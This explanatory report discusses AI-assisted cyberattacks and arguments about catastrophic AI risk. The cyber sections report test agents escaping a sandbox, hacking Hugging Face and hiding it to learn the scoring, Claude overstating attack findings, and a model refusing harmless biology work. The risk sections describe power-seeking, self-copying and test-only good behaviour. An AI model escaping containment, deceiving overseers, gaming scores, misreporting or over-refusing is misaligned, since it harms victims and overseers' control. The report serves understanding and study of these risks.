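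Anthropic used a different kind of exercise for Mythos 5.2 in November, giving teams of specialists 16 hours on scenarios involving rare-earth metals or viruses that infect bacteria. The blogger thezvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for the work done with Opus 5.5. These estimates are expert guesses, not measured differences between two groups. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of minor variations on existing work. thezvi agrees that the model falls short of the CB-2 threshold, but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what score would have met it.

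Anthropic ran most of the tests on Mythos 5.1 itself. For the 5.2 model, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names three outside testers: METR, Frontier Design and the UK government's AI Security Institute. MCNAIR, which published an independent review of the CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5.1, wants outsiders to help design the novel-weapons tests and assess the risk independently. It also wants larger trials with human participants. Designing the tests is more demanding than checking a company's conclusion, and the "not CB-2" judgement would be easier to trust if an outside body did both.

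The public uses these models through filters that block some requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85 per cent, because the model had been refusing too much harmless work, but kept blocking areas such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2 blocks about 40 per cent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 did, and Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. Fewer refusals needn't mean weaker protection if the requests the model now answers are harmless. But filters in general have a mixed record. Nearly 90 per cent of participants in Scale AI's study said they had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards.

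If the best open-weight models are still less than a year behind the closed ones, anyone can now download a model about as capable as those the Active Site beginners used and run it without filters. The remaining barriers for that person are skill and materials. Governments can limit access to materials, and the United States has recently imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which apply regardless of which AI model, if any, the customer used.

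## Computer attacks by people using AI and by AI agents

A computer attack consists of commands, programs and messages, which a language model can write and an agent can run or send. It has no physical stage like that of laboratory work, where a beginner who gets good advice from a chatbot still has to buy supplies and handle living cells. Computer attacks using AI have already had victims and led to arrests and government warnings.

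Many attacks exploit a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider do something the system's owner did not allow. The software's maker repairs the flaw with a patch. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before the maker knows about it. Malware is software made to do harm.

AI can help with an attack by explaining things, by writing code or by carrying out the attack itself. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, had collected 289 reported attacks by 17 November and sorted them by how much of the work AI did. AI only assisted a person in 197 of them, did some of the attacking in 67 and ran on its own in 25.

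| Year | Reported attacks | AI did at least some of the attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

The database counts published reports, so some of the rise may come from security companies looking harder. It includes deepfake frauds such as the Arup case, and only 57 of the 289 entries are based on reports from two or more independent publishers. The growing share of attacks carried out by AI is harder to explain by extra attention alone, although an attack by an agent is more newsworthy than a criminal asking a chatbot a question.

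### When the model explains

A chatbot can speed up learning by explaining a manual or an error message, but free courses, forums and videos already teach the same material. South Korean police believe the alleged leader of a hacking group taught himself from blogs and YouTube, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations*. He had also worked in penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems and report the flaws. A chatbot's explanations would probably add little for him, but they could add more for a beginner who gets stuck and has nobody to ask.

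Safeguards on explaining attacks are difficult to design because security staff and criminals ask many of the same questions. A model that refuses to explain an attack also withholds that information from the people who have to stop it. An explanation does no damage until somebody acts on it, so the main change in risk is a gradual rise in the number of competent attackers.

### When the model writes the code

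Criminals used to need programming skills to write malware, or money to buy it from a programmer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a criminal with only basic coding skills who was selling ransomware made with AI. Ransomware locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to release them. Criminals could already rent it from professional gangs, so this seller gave buyers little except another supplier. The larger change was that someone with basic skills could make and sell it.

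Unlike a biological weapon, a working program also takes almost no effort to copy, and the next user doesn't need any of the skill that went into writing it.

Anthropic (2026) later studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them (560) had used AI to make attack tools such as malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The share among all misusers, including those Anthropic didn't catch, may be lower, because requests for malware are easier to spot than innocent-sounding questions. The figure also doesn't show how many of the tools worked or reached a victim.

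AI can also help with the rarer skill of turning an unknown flaw into an attack. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day attack tool that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its discovery of the flaw may have prevented that. Both the use of AI and the prevention are Google's judgements, but if they are right, the attack was stopped before there were any victims.

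### The espionage campaign of 2025

A person who directs an AI agent can attack many organisations without doing each step by hand. This can sharply increase the number of attempts in the earlier sum for expected harm, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published in November, was the first detailed account of such a campaign. It attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful break-ins. It noticed the activity in mid-September, then spent ten days banning accounts and warning the organisations affected.

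Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from looking for a flaw to using it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. At ten minutes per target, one person could supervise attacks on 48 targets in an eight-hour day.

The percentage measures effort, so it doesn't mean that the campaign would have been 80 to 90 per cent as successful without people. If an operator has to approve each break-in, the attack can't continue without the operator, however little of the work they do. Anthropic doesn't show how it arrived at the figure.

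Claude was also unreliable. It often overstated what it had found, and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully automatic attacks.

Several outside security researchers were sceptical at the time. Some doubted that hackers could get so much reliable work from a model that often frustrated ordinary users. Others complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other investigators look for the same attackers. Without them, outsiders couldn't check much of the account. Independent confirmation would have helped, since Anthropic was describing misuse of a product that it also sells to defenders, though the criticism doesn't show that the company was wrong. Its September 2026 report includes these traces for some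 of its cases.

### Directed attacks in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These are its largest intrusion cases.

| Who, according to Anthropic | Targets | What AI did | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state spies | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Helped at every stage, and rebuilt tools that security software had detected | Hundreds of gigabytes of data, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency |
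| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Technology companies, an airline and others | Nearly all the work in one break-in | Over a terabyte from one company, including millions of payment card records |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Searched for new flaws while its users were away | Personal records of students and citizens |
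| One French-speaking activist | European political parties, media and think tanks | Helped build tools and managed other agents | About 140,000 records, some showing people's political opinions |

In one case, the criminals used a single stolen access token, which is similar to a temporary password, to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they collected more than 2,100 such tokens from over 40 organisations in 34 hours.

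The title of CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) gives Anthropic's main conclusion. The cases only partly support it, because suspected state spies ran the most extensive campaign. Spies stole government email long before language models existed, so for them AI mostly adds speed. The activist's case is better evidence that AI gives small attackers new abilities. Anthropic says such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier, but it has no comparison group of similar people working without AI. It also says it chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones. None of the intrusions used Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable models.

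Some attackers stole other companies' access to AI models and ran their attacks through it. The company whose access was stolen then pays for the computing, and the activity appears under its name. Closing the account works less well here because it belongs to an innocent customer.

Refusals by commercial models still make a difference. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* describes an investigation by the security company Acronis into one operator who targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Commercial models helped to build the operator's system but refused to find or exploit security flaws, so the operator turned to weaker models on rented hardware. The campaign still exposed medical and personal data held by universities and emergency services. The refusals seem to have only slowed the attacker, and they will matter less as freely downloadable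 models improve.

The security company Gambit Security blames another small group for break-ins at nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026) reports that the group used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 was almost a year old by then, so the attackers did not depend entirely on the newest models.

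### Arrests and warnings in autumn 2026

Police evidence is independent of a company's account of its own product. In October, South Korean police announced that they had arrested seven people accused of hacking about 90 organisations, including hospitals and universities, and stealing 8.2 million records. The seven also allegedly threatened 38 of the victims with publication of the stolen records and demanded a total of 360 million won (about $272,000).

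The 90 attacks began in September 2025, and their alleged leader reportedly started using AI extensively only in August 2026, although Korea JoongAng Daily's headline suggests that AI was behind all of them. Police say his use of AI greatly expanded the operation, but they have not published the number of organisations attacked each month before and after August, which would show by how much. A 19-year-old in Bulgaria faces three charges over attacks on broadcasters, state bodies and companies. Investigators say he used AI to extract data on thousands of people, according to BNT, Bulgaria's national television service, which was one of the targets.

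In November several governments warned about agents that carry out attacks with little supervision. The FBI said that attackers had been using one freely available tool since at least August and had sometimes gained high-level access within three hours. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* (2026) reports that one campaign against South Korean financial institutions stole the personal information of about 67,000 people. In another, attackers tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 organisations, a figure that includes failed attempts.

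Amazon recorded similar agents attacking its decoy computers but could not verify the agents' reports of what they had achieved elsewhere. Caution about such reports is sensible given the false ones in the 2025 campaign, and an agent's log may be poor evidence even against the person who ran it.

Switzerland confirmed its first cases in the same month. *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, an advisory published on 24 November by the country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the agents had broken in every time. Two days later the centre's director, Florian Schütz, said that four of the five attacks had succeeded. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor his interview explains the change. Five cases are too few to establish a success rate of 80 per cent, which would be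 alarming. The small and medium-sized companies among the victims also came forward voluntarily, and similar companies whose defences worked may have had nothing to report.

Google made the strongest claim about autonomy. *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in April the company's threat analysts had not yet widely seen fully automatic attacks on a mass scale. By mid-November they believed they had found the first break-in that AI carried out from beginning to end without human involvement. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the targets included French media, entertainment and education websites. People still built the system and ordered the attack, but the operator no longer had to approve each step, so the number of attacks depended less on how many hours that person could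 work.

### A simulated attack with 32 steps

Criminal cases show how attackers used AI models in attacks that were detected. To test what models can do, the UK government's AI Security Institute simulated a company's computer network and designed a 32-step attack that ends with control of the whole network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the full attack in three of ten attempts, and a later version did so in six of ten.

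With only ten attempts, the early version's true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, and the later version's from about 26 to 88 per cent. These ranges overlap a good deal, so the doubling is weak evidence that the later version was better. Finishing at all is stronger evidence that Mythos Preview had an ability that an average of 16 steps does not demonstrate.

A long attack magnifies small differences in skill. If a model has the same independent chance p of completing each step, its chance of completing all of them is

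p³².

A model that succeeds at each step of a 32-step attack 96.3 per cent of the time will finish about 30 per cent of its attempts. Raising the success rate per step to 98.4 per cent doubles the completion rate to about 60 per cent. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can retry some of them, but the calculation shows why completion rates can rise suddenly after months of modest progress.

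The same arithmetic helps defenders. The simulated network had no active defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. Suppose a security team had a 5 per cent chance (an invented figure) of noticing and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps. The attack would go unnoticed to the end only 0.95³² ≈ 19 per cent of the time, and a 60 per cent completion rate would fall to about 12 per cent. Otto reports that the automated tools Google found leave noisy traces, so a defender who is watching may do better than that. Many small organisations have nobody watching at night, and for them the undefended simulation may be more realistic.

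### When agents attack without permission

A person intended each of the attacks described so far. But in July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to.

OpenAI was testing the models inside a sandbox. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reports that they got out onto the open internet, and that about 700 agents then hacked Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done, all while trying to complete the test. METR, one of the organisations that investigated, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although the test was supposed to keep them apart. OpenAI called the episode a "significant security incident". California has since sued the company over its agents' hacking.

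Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its own models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April and that a harmful program Mythos 5 published had run on 15 systems. Meta disclosed a similar case in early August.

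ABC News reports that in all of these incidents, the companies had removed safeguards to find out what the models could do. In the Anthropic and Meta cases, people had also given the models internet access, on purpose or by mistake. The incidents therefore can't show how often a chatbot or agent sold to the public would attack a stranger's computer. They also can't show how often such tests go wrong, because it is unclear how many similar tests ended without trouble.

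Experts disagree about what the agents' behaviour means. In a reader Q&A reposted by the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva, a journalist argues that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were following instructions to pass a test. She adds that her sources warn against attributing intentions to AI, and that doing so helps companies that want favourable regulation. METR found that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test was scored. This gives her reading some support, because attacking Hugging Face would make sense as a way to get a better result.

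Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology gave ABC News the more worrying interpretation. She said the agents tried to deceive the people monitoring them and pursued an intermediate goal outside the expected limits of the test. She said the next swarm might attack hospitals if its instructions were vague.

These readings conflict less than they seem to. A manager who tells a salesman to win a contract has not asked him to burgle a competitor's office, even if the burglary helps. A salesman who did so would be pursuing his goal but exceeding his instructions. In the same way, the agents could have been working towards the score they were given and still have exceeded what the testers allowed. Explaining this does not require hatred of people or a desire for power. It is misalignment by the definition used earlier, because OpenAI wanted to measure the models' skill and the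 agents went after information about the scoring.

The useful disagreement is about how easily developers could prevent agents from leaving a test. If the agents left when their instructions didn't clearly forbid it, better instructions and a stronger sandbox may be enough. The problem is harder if they would leave despite an explicit ban. Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same task many times, with and without the ban, and by changing whether leaving improves the score. They would need to use a network with no route to real companies.

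Jackson's hospital example is possible, but it is not a forecast based on past cases. An agent would need tools, weak safeguards and a reason to treat a hospital's computers as relevant to its task. The first two no longer require a leading laboratory, because anyone can connect an open-weight model to tools and remove its refusals. Such a person may also write far worse instructions than a professional tester would.

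### Will attackers keep the advantage?

Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open models added little risk in finding software flaws, assuming that defenders kept better access to new tools and that improving models did not give attackers the advantage. The first assumption has partly held, because Anthropic restricts access to Mythos and many defenders can therefore use a stronger model than most criminals can. The evidence on the second assumption is more mixed.

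Defenders also benefit from AI. South Korean police used their own AI system to go through the victims' logs and caught all seven suspects within four months of opening the investigation. Anthropic used Claude to analyse the 2025 campaign. According to Constantin (2026), in *Swiss cyber chief*, Schütz also points out that agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw, and his agency wants organisations to install critical patches within 24 hours.

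Some people conclude that attackers' advantage is temporary. A software company can search its own code for flaws before releasing it, using the same kind of model as the attackers and with better access to the code. Each fix removes a flaw for every customer. On this view, once companies have fixed the backlog of old ones, anyone's agents will have fewer flaws to find.

The weakness in that argument is the delay between repairing a flaw and installing the repair. In the simplest model, if organisations take T days on average to install a patch, the share still exposed after t days is

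e^(−t/T).

Suppose, using invented figures, that T is 30 days. If attackers need two weeks to prepare an attack on a newly announced flaw, 63 per cent of organisations are still exposed when it begins. If AI cuts the preparation to one day, the share rises to 97 per cent. If organisations also cut their average patching time to one day, it falls to 37 per cent. Faster patching could therefore more than cancel out the attackers' extra speed. But a small firm with no technical staff will struggle to patch that quickly, and a hospital can't restart its equipment whenever a patch comes out.

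Google's figures suggest that attackers are finding more flaws or finding them sooner. Otto reports that Google counted 22 zero-days in use in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. One month may be unusual, better detection would also raise the count, and the count doesn't show which attackers used AI. AI has also produced a lot of useless attack code. After a software maker patched two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, and most didn't work.

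Better code can't fix every weakness either. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September and says the attacks have become faster, more persistent and cheaper. The Hacker News reports that they exploit old weaknesses, such as passwords left in public code and systems that don't require a password. People make these mistakes out of habit, and will keep making them in new systems after software makers have cleared the backlog of flaws in old ones. The temporary-advantage view is therefore more convincing for large software companies than for the thousands of organisations that use their products carelessly.

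### Lasting and physical harm

The best-documented harm is the theft of information, and its effects can last. A victim can change a password but can't easily change a date of birth, a medical history or an identity number. South Korean police say they recovered all the stolen records containing personal information, but recovering a file doesn't prove that nobody copied it first. The 140,000 records that the activist took from a platform for managing political campaigns could expose people to harassment for their politics long after the flaw is fixed. Extortion adds direct costs. One criminal group in Anthropic's report wanted between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data taken from a single victim.

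The British agency also reports that agents caused downtime on internet-connected systems in some incidents. A Russian-language news report, *ИИ-агенты взломали критическую инфраструктуру Швейцарии* (2026), says the European Commission confirmed a break-in affecting its staff, medical and translation systems, but does not mention any interruption of service.

The attacks on infrastructure came closest to causing physical harm. In Switzerland, attackers broke into two of the three critical infrastructure operators they targeted, without causing major disruption. CNA's *AI agents used in five cyber attacks in Switzerland, government says* reports that the targets included suppliers of electricity, water and telecommunications, whereas The Hacker News presents these only as examples of what Switzerland counts as critical infrastructure. The agency has not said which systems the attackers reached,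 and access to a water company's office computers would not necessarily let them control its pumps. In Anthropic's September report, criminals who broke into an energy company claimed that they could control the current in customers' home car chargers, but no report says that they did so.

None of these cases involved a documented death, injury or piece of destroyed equipment. Attackers without modern AI have done worse. Hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours in December 2015, and the WannaCry malware led English hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments in 2017. The Ukrainian attack took a skilled team months to prepare. An AI agent that reduced the preparation to days would add a great deal of risk, even though the attack itself would not be new.

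## How catastrophic-risk arguments about advanced AI work

The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, and people could still shut them down. Arguments about an AI catastrophe concern later, far more capable agents that would pursue aims that conflict with ours and could prevent us from shutting them down. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) splits the main argument into six premises and gives each a probability, so readers can say which step they doubt. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on such risks.

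### Carlsmith's six premises

The premises describe what might happen by 2070. Each assumes that the ones before it are true.

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering or persuasion. These systems will also make and carry out plans, and will model fairly accurately what they could gain from power over people. (65 per cent)
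2. People will have strong incentives to build such systems. (80 per cent)
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use. (40 per cent)
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. (65 per cent)
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. (40 per cent)
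6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe. (95 per cent)

The argument rests on the hypothesis that power is useful for almost any goal, including a harmless one. An agent with a long-term plan can usually achieve more if it has money, computers and influence, and it can achieve nothing once somebody switches it off. For example, an agent with the job of raising a charity's income would benefit from access to more bank accounts and from a spare copy of itself where the charity's staff can't delete it. It could have these reasons to seek power even if nobody programmed it to want power and it didn't hate anyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence, an imaginary system far more capable than any human, that turns the whole Earth into factories because its only job is to make paper clips.

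This is why Carlsmith thinks losing control of such agents would differ from an ordinary industrial accident. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but unlike these agents, it can't make plans to resist containment.

The third premise needs explaining, since a company would hardly choose to release a system that might act against its customers. Developers can test how a system behaves, but with present methods they can't directly read or set its goals. A system that behaves well in general would get the same score as one that behaves well only during tests. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists the ability to tell training from real use as a precondition for this kind of problem. Carlsmith doubts that such deception would be common, partly because developers will be looking for it. But a company might also release a risky system because it overestimates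 its own control, or because a careful version would cost more and a rival is about to launch.

He expects people to fight back at the fourth and fifth steps. A trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so he thinks smaller failures would probably come first and lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps treaties. Nuclear accidents, for example, led some countries to use less nuclear power. These corrections could fail if AI's abilities rose too quickly, or if a system behaved well for years after its release because open resistance wasn't yet worth the risk.

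### What the numbers do

Multiplying the six estimates gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05,

or about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for versions that don't fit every premise. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent without publishing new figures for the separate premises.

The last column of this table shows the total if one premise were certain and the other five kept their original values.

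| Premise | Estimate | Which systems it concerns | Total if certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are possible | 65% | Later ones in 2021, partly present ones now | 7.9% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | Present and later ones | 6.4% |
| 3. Alignment is hard | 40% | Later ones | 12.8% |
| 4. Some seek power, with huge damage | 65% | Later ones only | 7.9% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | Later ones only | 12.8% |
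| 6. This is a catastrophe | 95% | None, since it is a judgement about the future's value | 5.4% |

The third and fifth premises matter most because their probabilities could rise the most, though they could also fall a lot. Cutting the third from 40 to 10 per cent reduces the total to 1.3 per cent, and raising it to 80 per cent increases the total to 10.3 per cent.

By late 2026, companies are already selling agents that make and carry out plans, so the first two premises look more likely than they did in 2021. It is less clear how accurately these agents model the benefits of having power. Someone who treats both premises as certain and keeps the same probabilities for the other four gets a total of 9.9 per cent.

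Carlsmith asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. His own central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood.

Multiplying the probabilities has problems too. A trillion dollars of damage would be evidence that alignment is very hard, so anyone estimating the fifth step should be more pessimistic than they were at the start, and people often forget to adjust. A long list of premises also tends to lower the result, because few people like to assign 99 per cent to anything. Carlsmith checked for this with a three-premise version, which again gave about 5 per cent (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20). He admits that it isn't much of a check, since he was already used to thinking in six steps.

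*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that the argument is about the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, when it should be about the chance of reaching a lasting state of safety. That might require several things to go right. To use invented figures, if there were five such conditions, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five would be only 59 per cent. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), sorts the ways humanity could survive into four: a scientific barrier stops progress, people ban the research, the systems turn out to have harmless goals, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Any one of these would be enough. If each had an independent 50 per cent chance, also an invented figure, the chance of all four failing would be only 6 per cent. The way someone divides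 up the problem can therefore change the estimate as much as any fact about AI.

Readers have criticised Carlsmith's 5 per cent risk estimate as both too low and too high. One commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post about his draft, points out that the estimate implies 95 per cent confidence that no such disaster will happen, which the commenter finds far too high. Carlsmith's own doubts are mostly that his estimate of the risk is too high. His story is one very specific way the future could go, such stories are usually wrong, and most of the people he discusses it with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

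### A fast loss of control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are much more certain. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone builds superhuman AI with anything like present methods, everyone will die. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarises their reasons: AI's abilities won't stop at the human level, the goals developers specify in training won't survive once a system can rewrite itself, and engineers can't inspect the plans of a neural network they trained rather than designed.

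If we take Carlsmith's first two premises as given, the probabilities he assigns to the other four multiply to about 10 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the equivalent figure close to 100 per cent. Part of the gap arises because they are considering different systems. Carlsmith's need only outperform the best humans at some important tasks, while Yudkowsky and Soares mean systems that are superhuman in every domain. The rest comes from a disagreement about whether people would get a second chance. Carlsmith expects smaller failures that people could learn from, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think a system able to overpower humanity would give no useful warning before it did so.

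Critics ask how a computer program would kill eight billion people. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Soares suggests that an AI might make new life forms in an automated laboratory. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thinks it could trick a person into building and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, replies that the order, temperature and surroundings all have to be right, and one misplaced piece ruins the result.

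People who share Soares's view often answer with a chess analogy. A beginner playing a grandmaster can't predict the moves but can safely predict who will win. That is a good reason not to demand an exact account of how an AI system would cause a catastrophe. But chess players start with equal pieces, and an AI system would start without a laboratory, hands or money. We need some reason to think it could get them before we can predict the result in the same way.

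### A person with a powerful tool

An AI system could contribute to a catastrophe without having the wrong aim. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal explainer, divides most fears into loss of control and human misuse. In a misuse scenario, someone asks an AI to help create a deadly virus, and it does so competently. RAND's 2025 report also treated biological weapons as a misuse risk. According to the Los Angeles Times, people oversaw and carried out the attack in the report's scenario, releasing pathogens in several places at once.

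The argument from deliberate misuse can replace Carlsmith's premises three to five with others: that the system can give decisive help, that a person with the motive can get access to it, and that defences fail. The biological and cyber evidence from present systems is therefore much more directly relevant to this argument than to Carlsmith's. His 5 per cent estimate excludes deliberate misuse, so anyone who wants a total estimate of catastrophic risk from AI has to add it.

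The two dangers can also require different remedies. Better alignment, in the narrow sense of making an AI do what its user intends, would reduce the risk of losing control but make the system more useful to a terrorist.

### Losing control slowly

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risk, in which an advanced AI causes a sudden catastrophe, from "accumulative" risk, in which ordinary harms weaken society until it can't absorb a shock. For example, cloned voices could teach people to distrust phone calls, fake news reports could teach them to distrust broadcasters, and hackers could expose everyone's bank details. A computer failure at a large bank, which might have caused a week of disruption ten years earlier, could then lead half the public to empty their accounts because they think the government's announcement that deposits are safe is fake.

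Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a different slow route to catastrophe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. Suppose a state gets 70 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages, and that share falls to 5 per cent over 30 years as AI takes over most jobs. The state then has less to lose by neglecting schools or ignoring a strike. People and companies hand over power through a series of individually sensible decisions, so no AI system has to rebel. David Krueger, one of the paper's authors, gives a similar account in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), saying that people increasingly delegate decisions to AI, including whom to kill in war.

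In a 2026 essay for Imagining the Digital Future, one of the paper's authors treats the fast and slow routes as leading to the same end. The author writes that human extinction may be "more likely than not" and calls for an international ban on building more powerful systems.

A slow process should leave time to change course. Voters could tax AI companies, for example, or require a human decision in court cases. Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests that changing course gets harder the longer people wait, because the workers and voters who want change would be losing the bargaining power to get it. Researchers can also observe the early stages of a slow route, such as falling trust or wages. They can't yet observe the final stage, in which people are unable to take the power back, and the case for catastrophe depends on that stage.

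### Would great ability bring great power?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reviewed the election deepfakes of 2024, make the most developed case against these arguments in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. Their use of "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity. They argue that people can keep control of AI, as they have of other tools, and that its effects will take decades to unfold.

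"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, and the adoption of those products, and argues that each stage has its own limit on speed. The AI program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas driverless cars needed over two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is useless for spotting a case before the doctor does. Factories took around 40 years to get much benefit from electricity because owners first had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

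If hospitals, banks and armies adopt AI this slowly, a system with bad aims will control little of importance. Intelligence doesn't automatically bring power either. Carlsmith concedes this, noting that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but don't control what happens to mice. He answers that a capable system could gain power in ordinary ways, by selling useful services, paying people, persuading them, blackmailing them or coordinating with copies of itself.

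Slow adoption protects against some dangers less than others. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that slow adoption supports their argument about jobs, while their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. A criminal can use a model to attack a hospital that hasn't adopted it. The 2025 essay also says that risks come mainly from using AI, not from developing it. But the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test inside OpenAI, before any customer was involved, so at least one serious incident didn't depend on adoption.

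*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on an AI-risk forum, argues that some of the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI wouldn't greatly outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The June 2026 preprint in which AI beat professional canvassers counts somewhat against that prediction, although giving to charity isn't quite the same as acting against one's own interests. Narayanan hasn't changed his main view. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he says people are right to study existential threats, but that the bottlenecks will spread AI's effects over "decades, not months or years".

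### Are language models a dead end?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and founder of AMI Labs, disputes the first premise. He has argued for years that a system trained mainly to predict text lacks a working model of the physical world and can't plan reliably, so making language models larger won't produce human-level intelligence. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that he considers an AI apocalypse "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

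If LeCun is right, there is strong reason to doubt forecasts for the next few years. But Carlsmith's first premise isn't limited to language models and allows until 2070. It would still be true if some other design worked, and LeCun's own company is trying to build one. The premise also requires a system to outperform humans only at some tasks that bring power, so a system could satisfy it without being able to load a dishwasher. LeCun's objection is therefore mostly a reason to expect the risk later, though a long delay would give people more time to work on the problem described in the third premise.

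### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years working on pre-training there and at OpenAI. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Minutes later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent.

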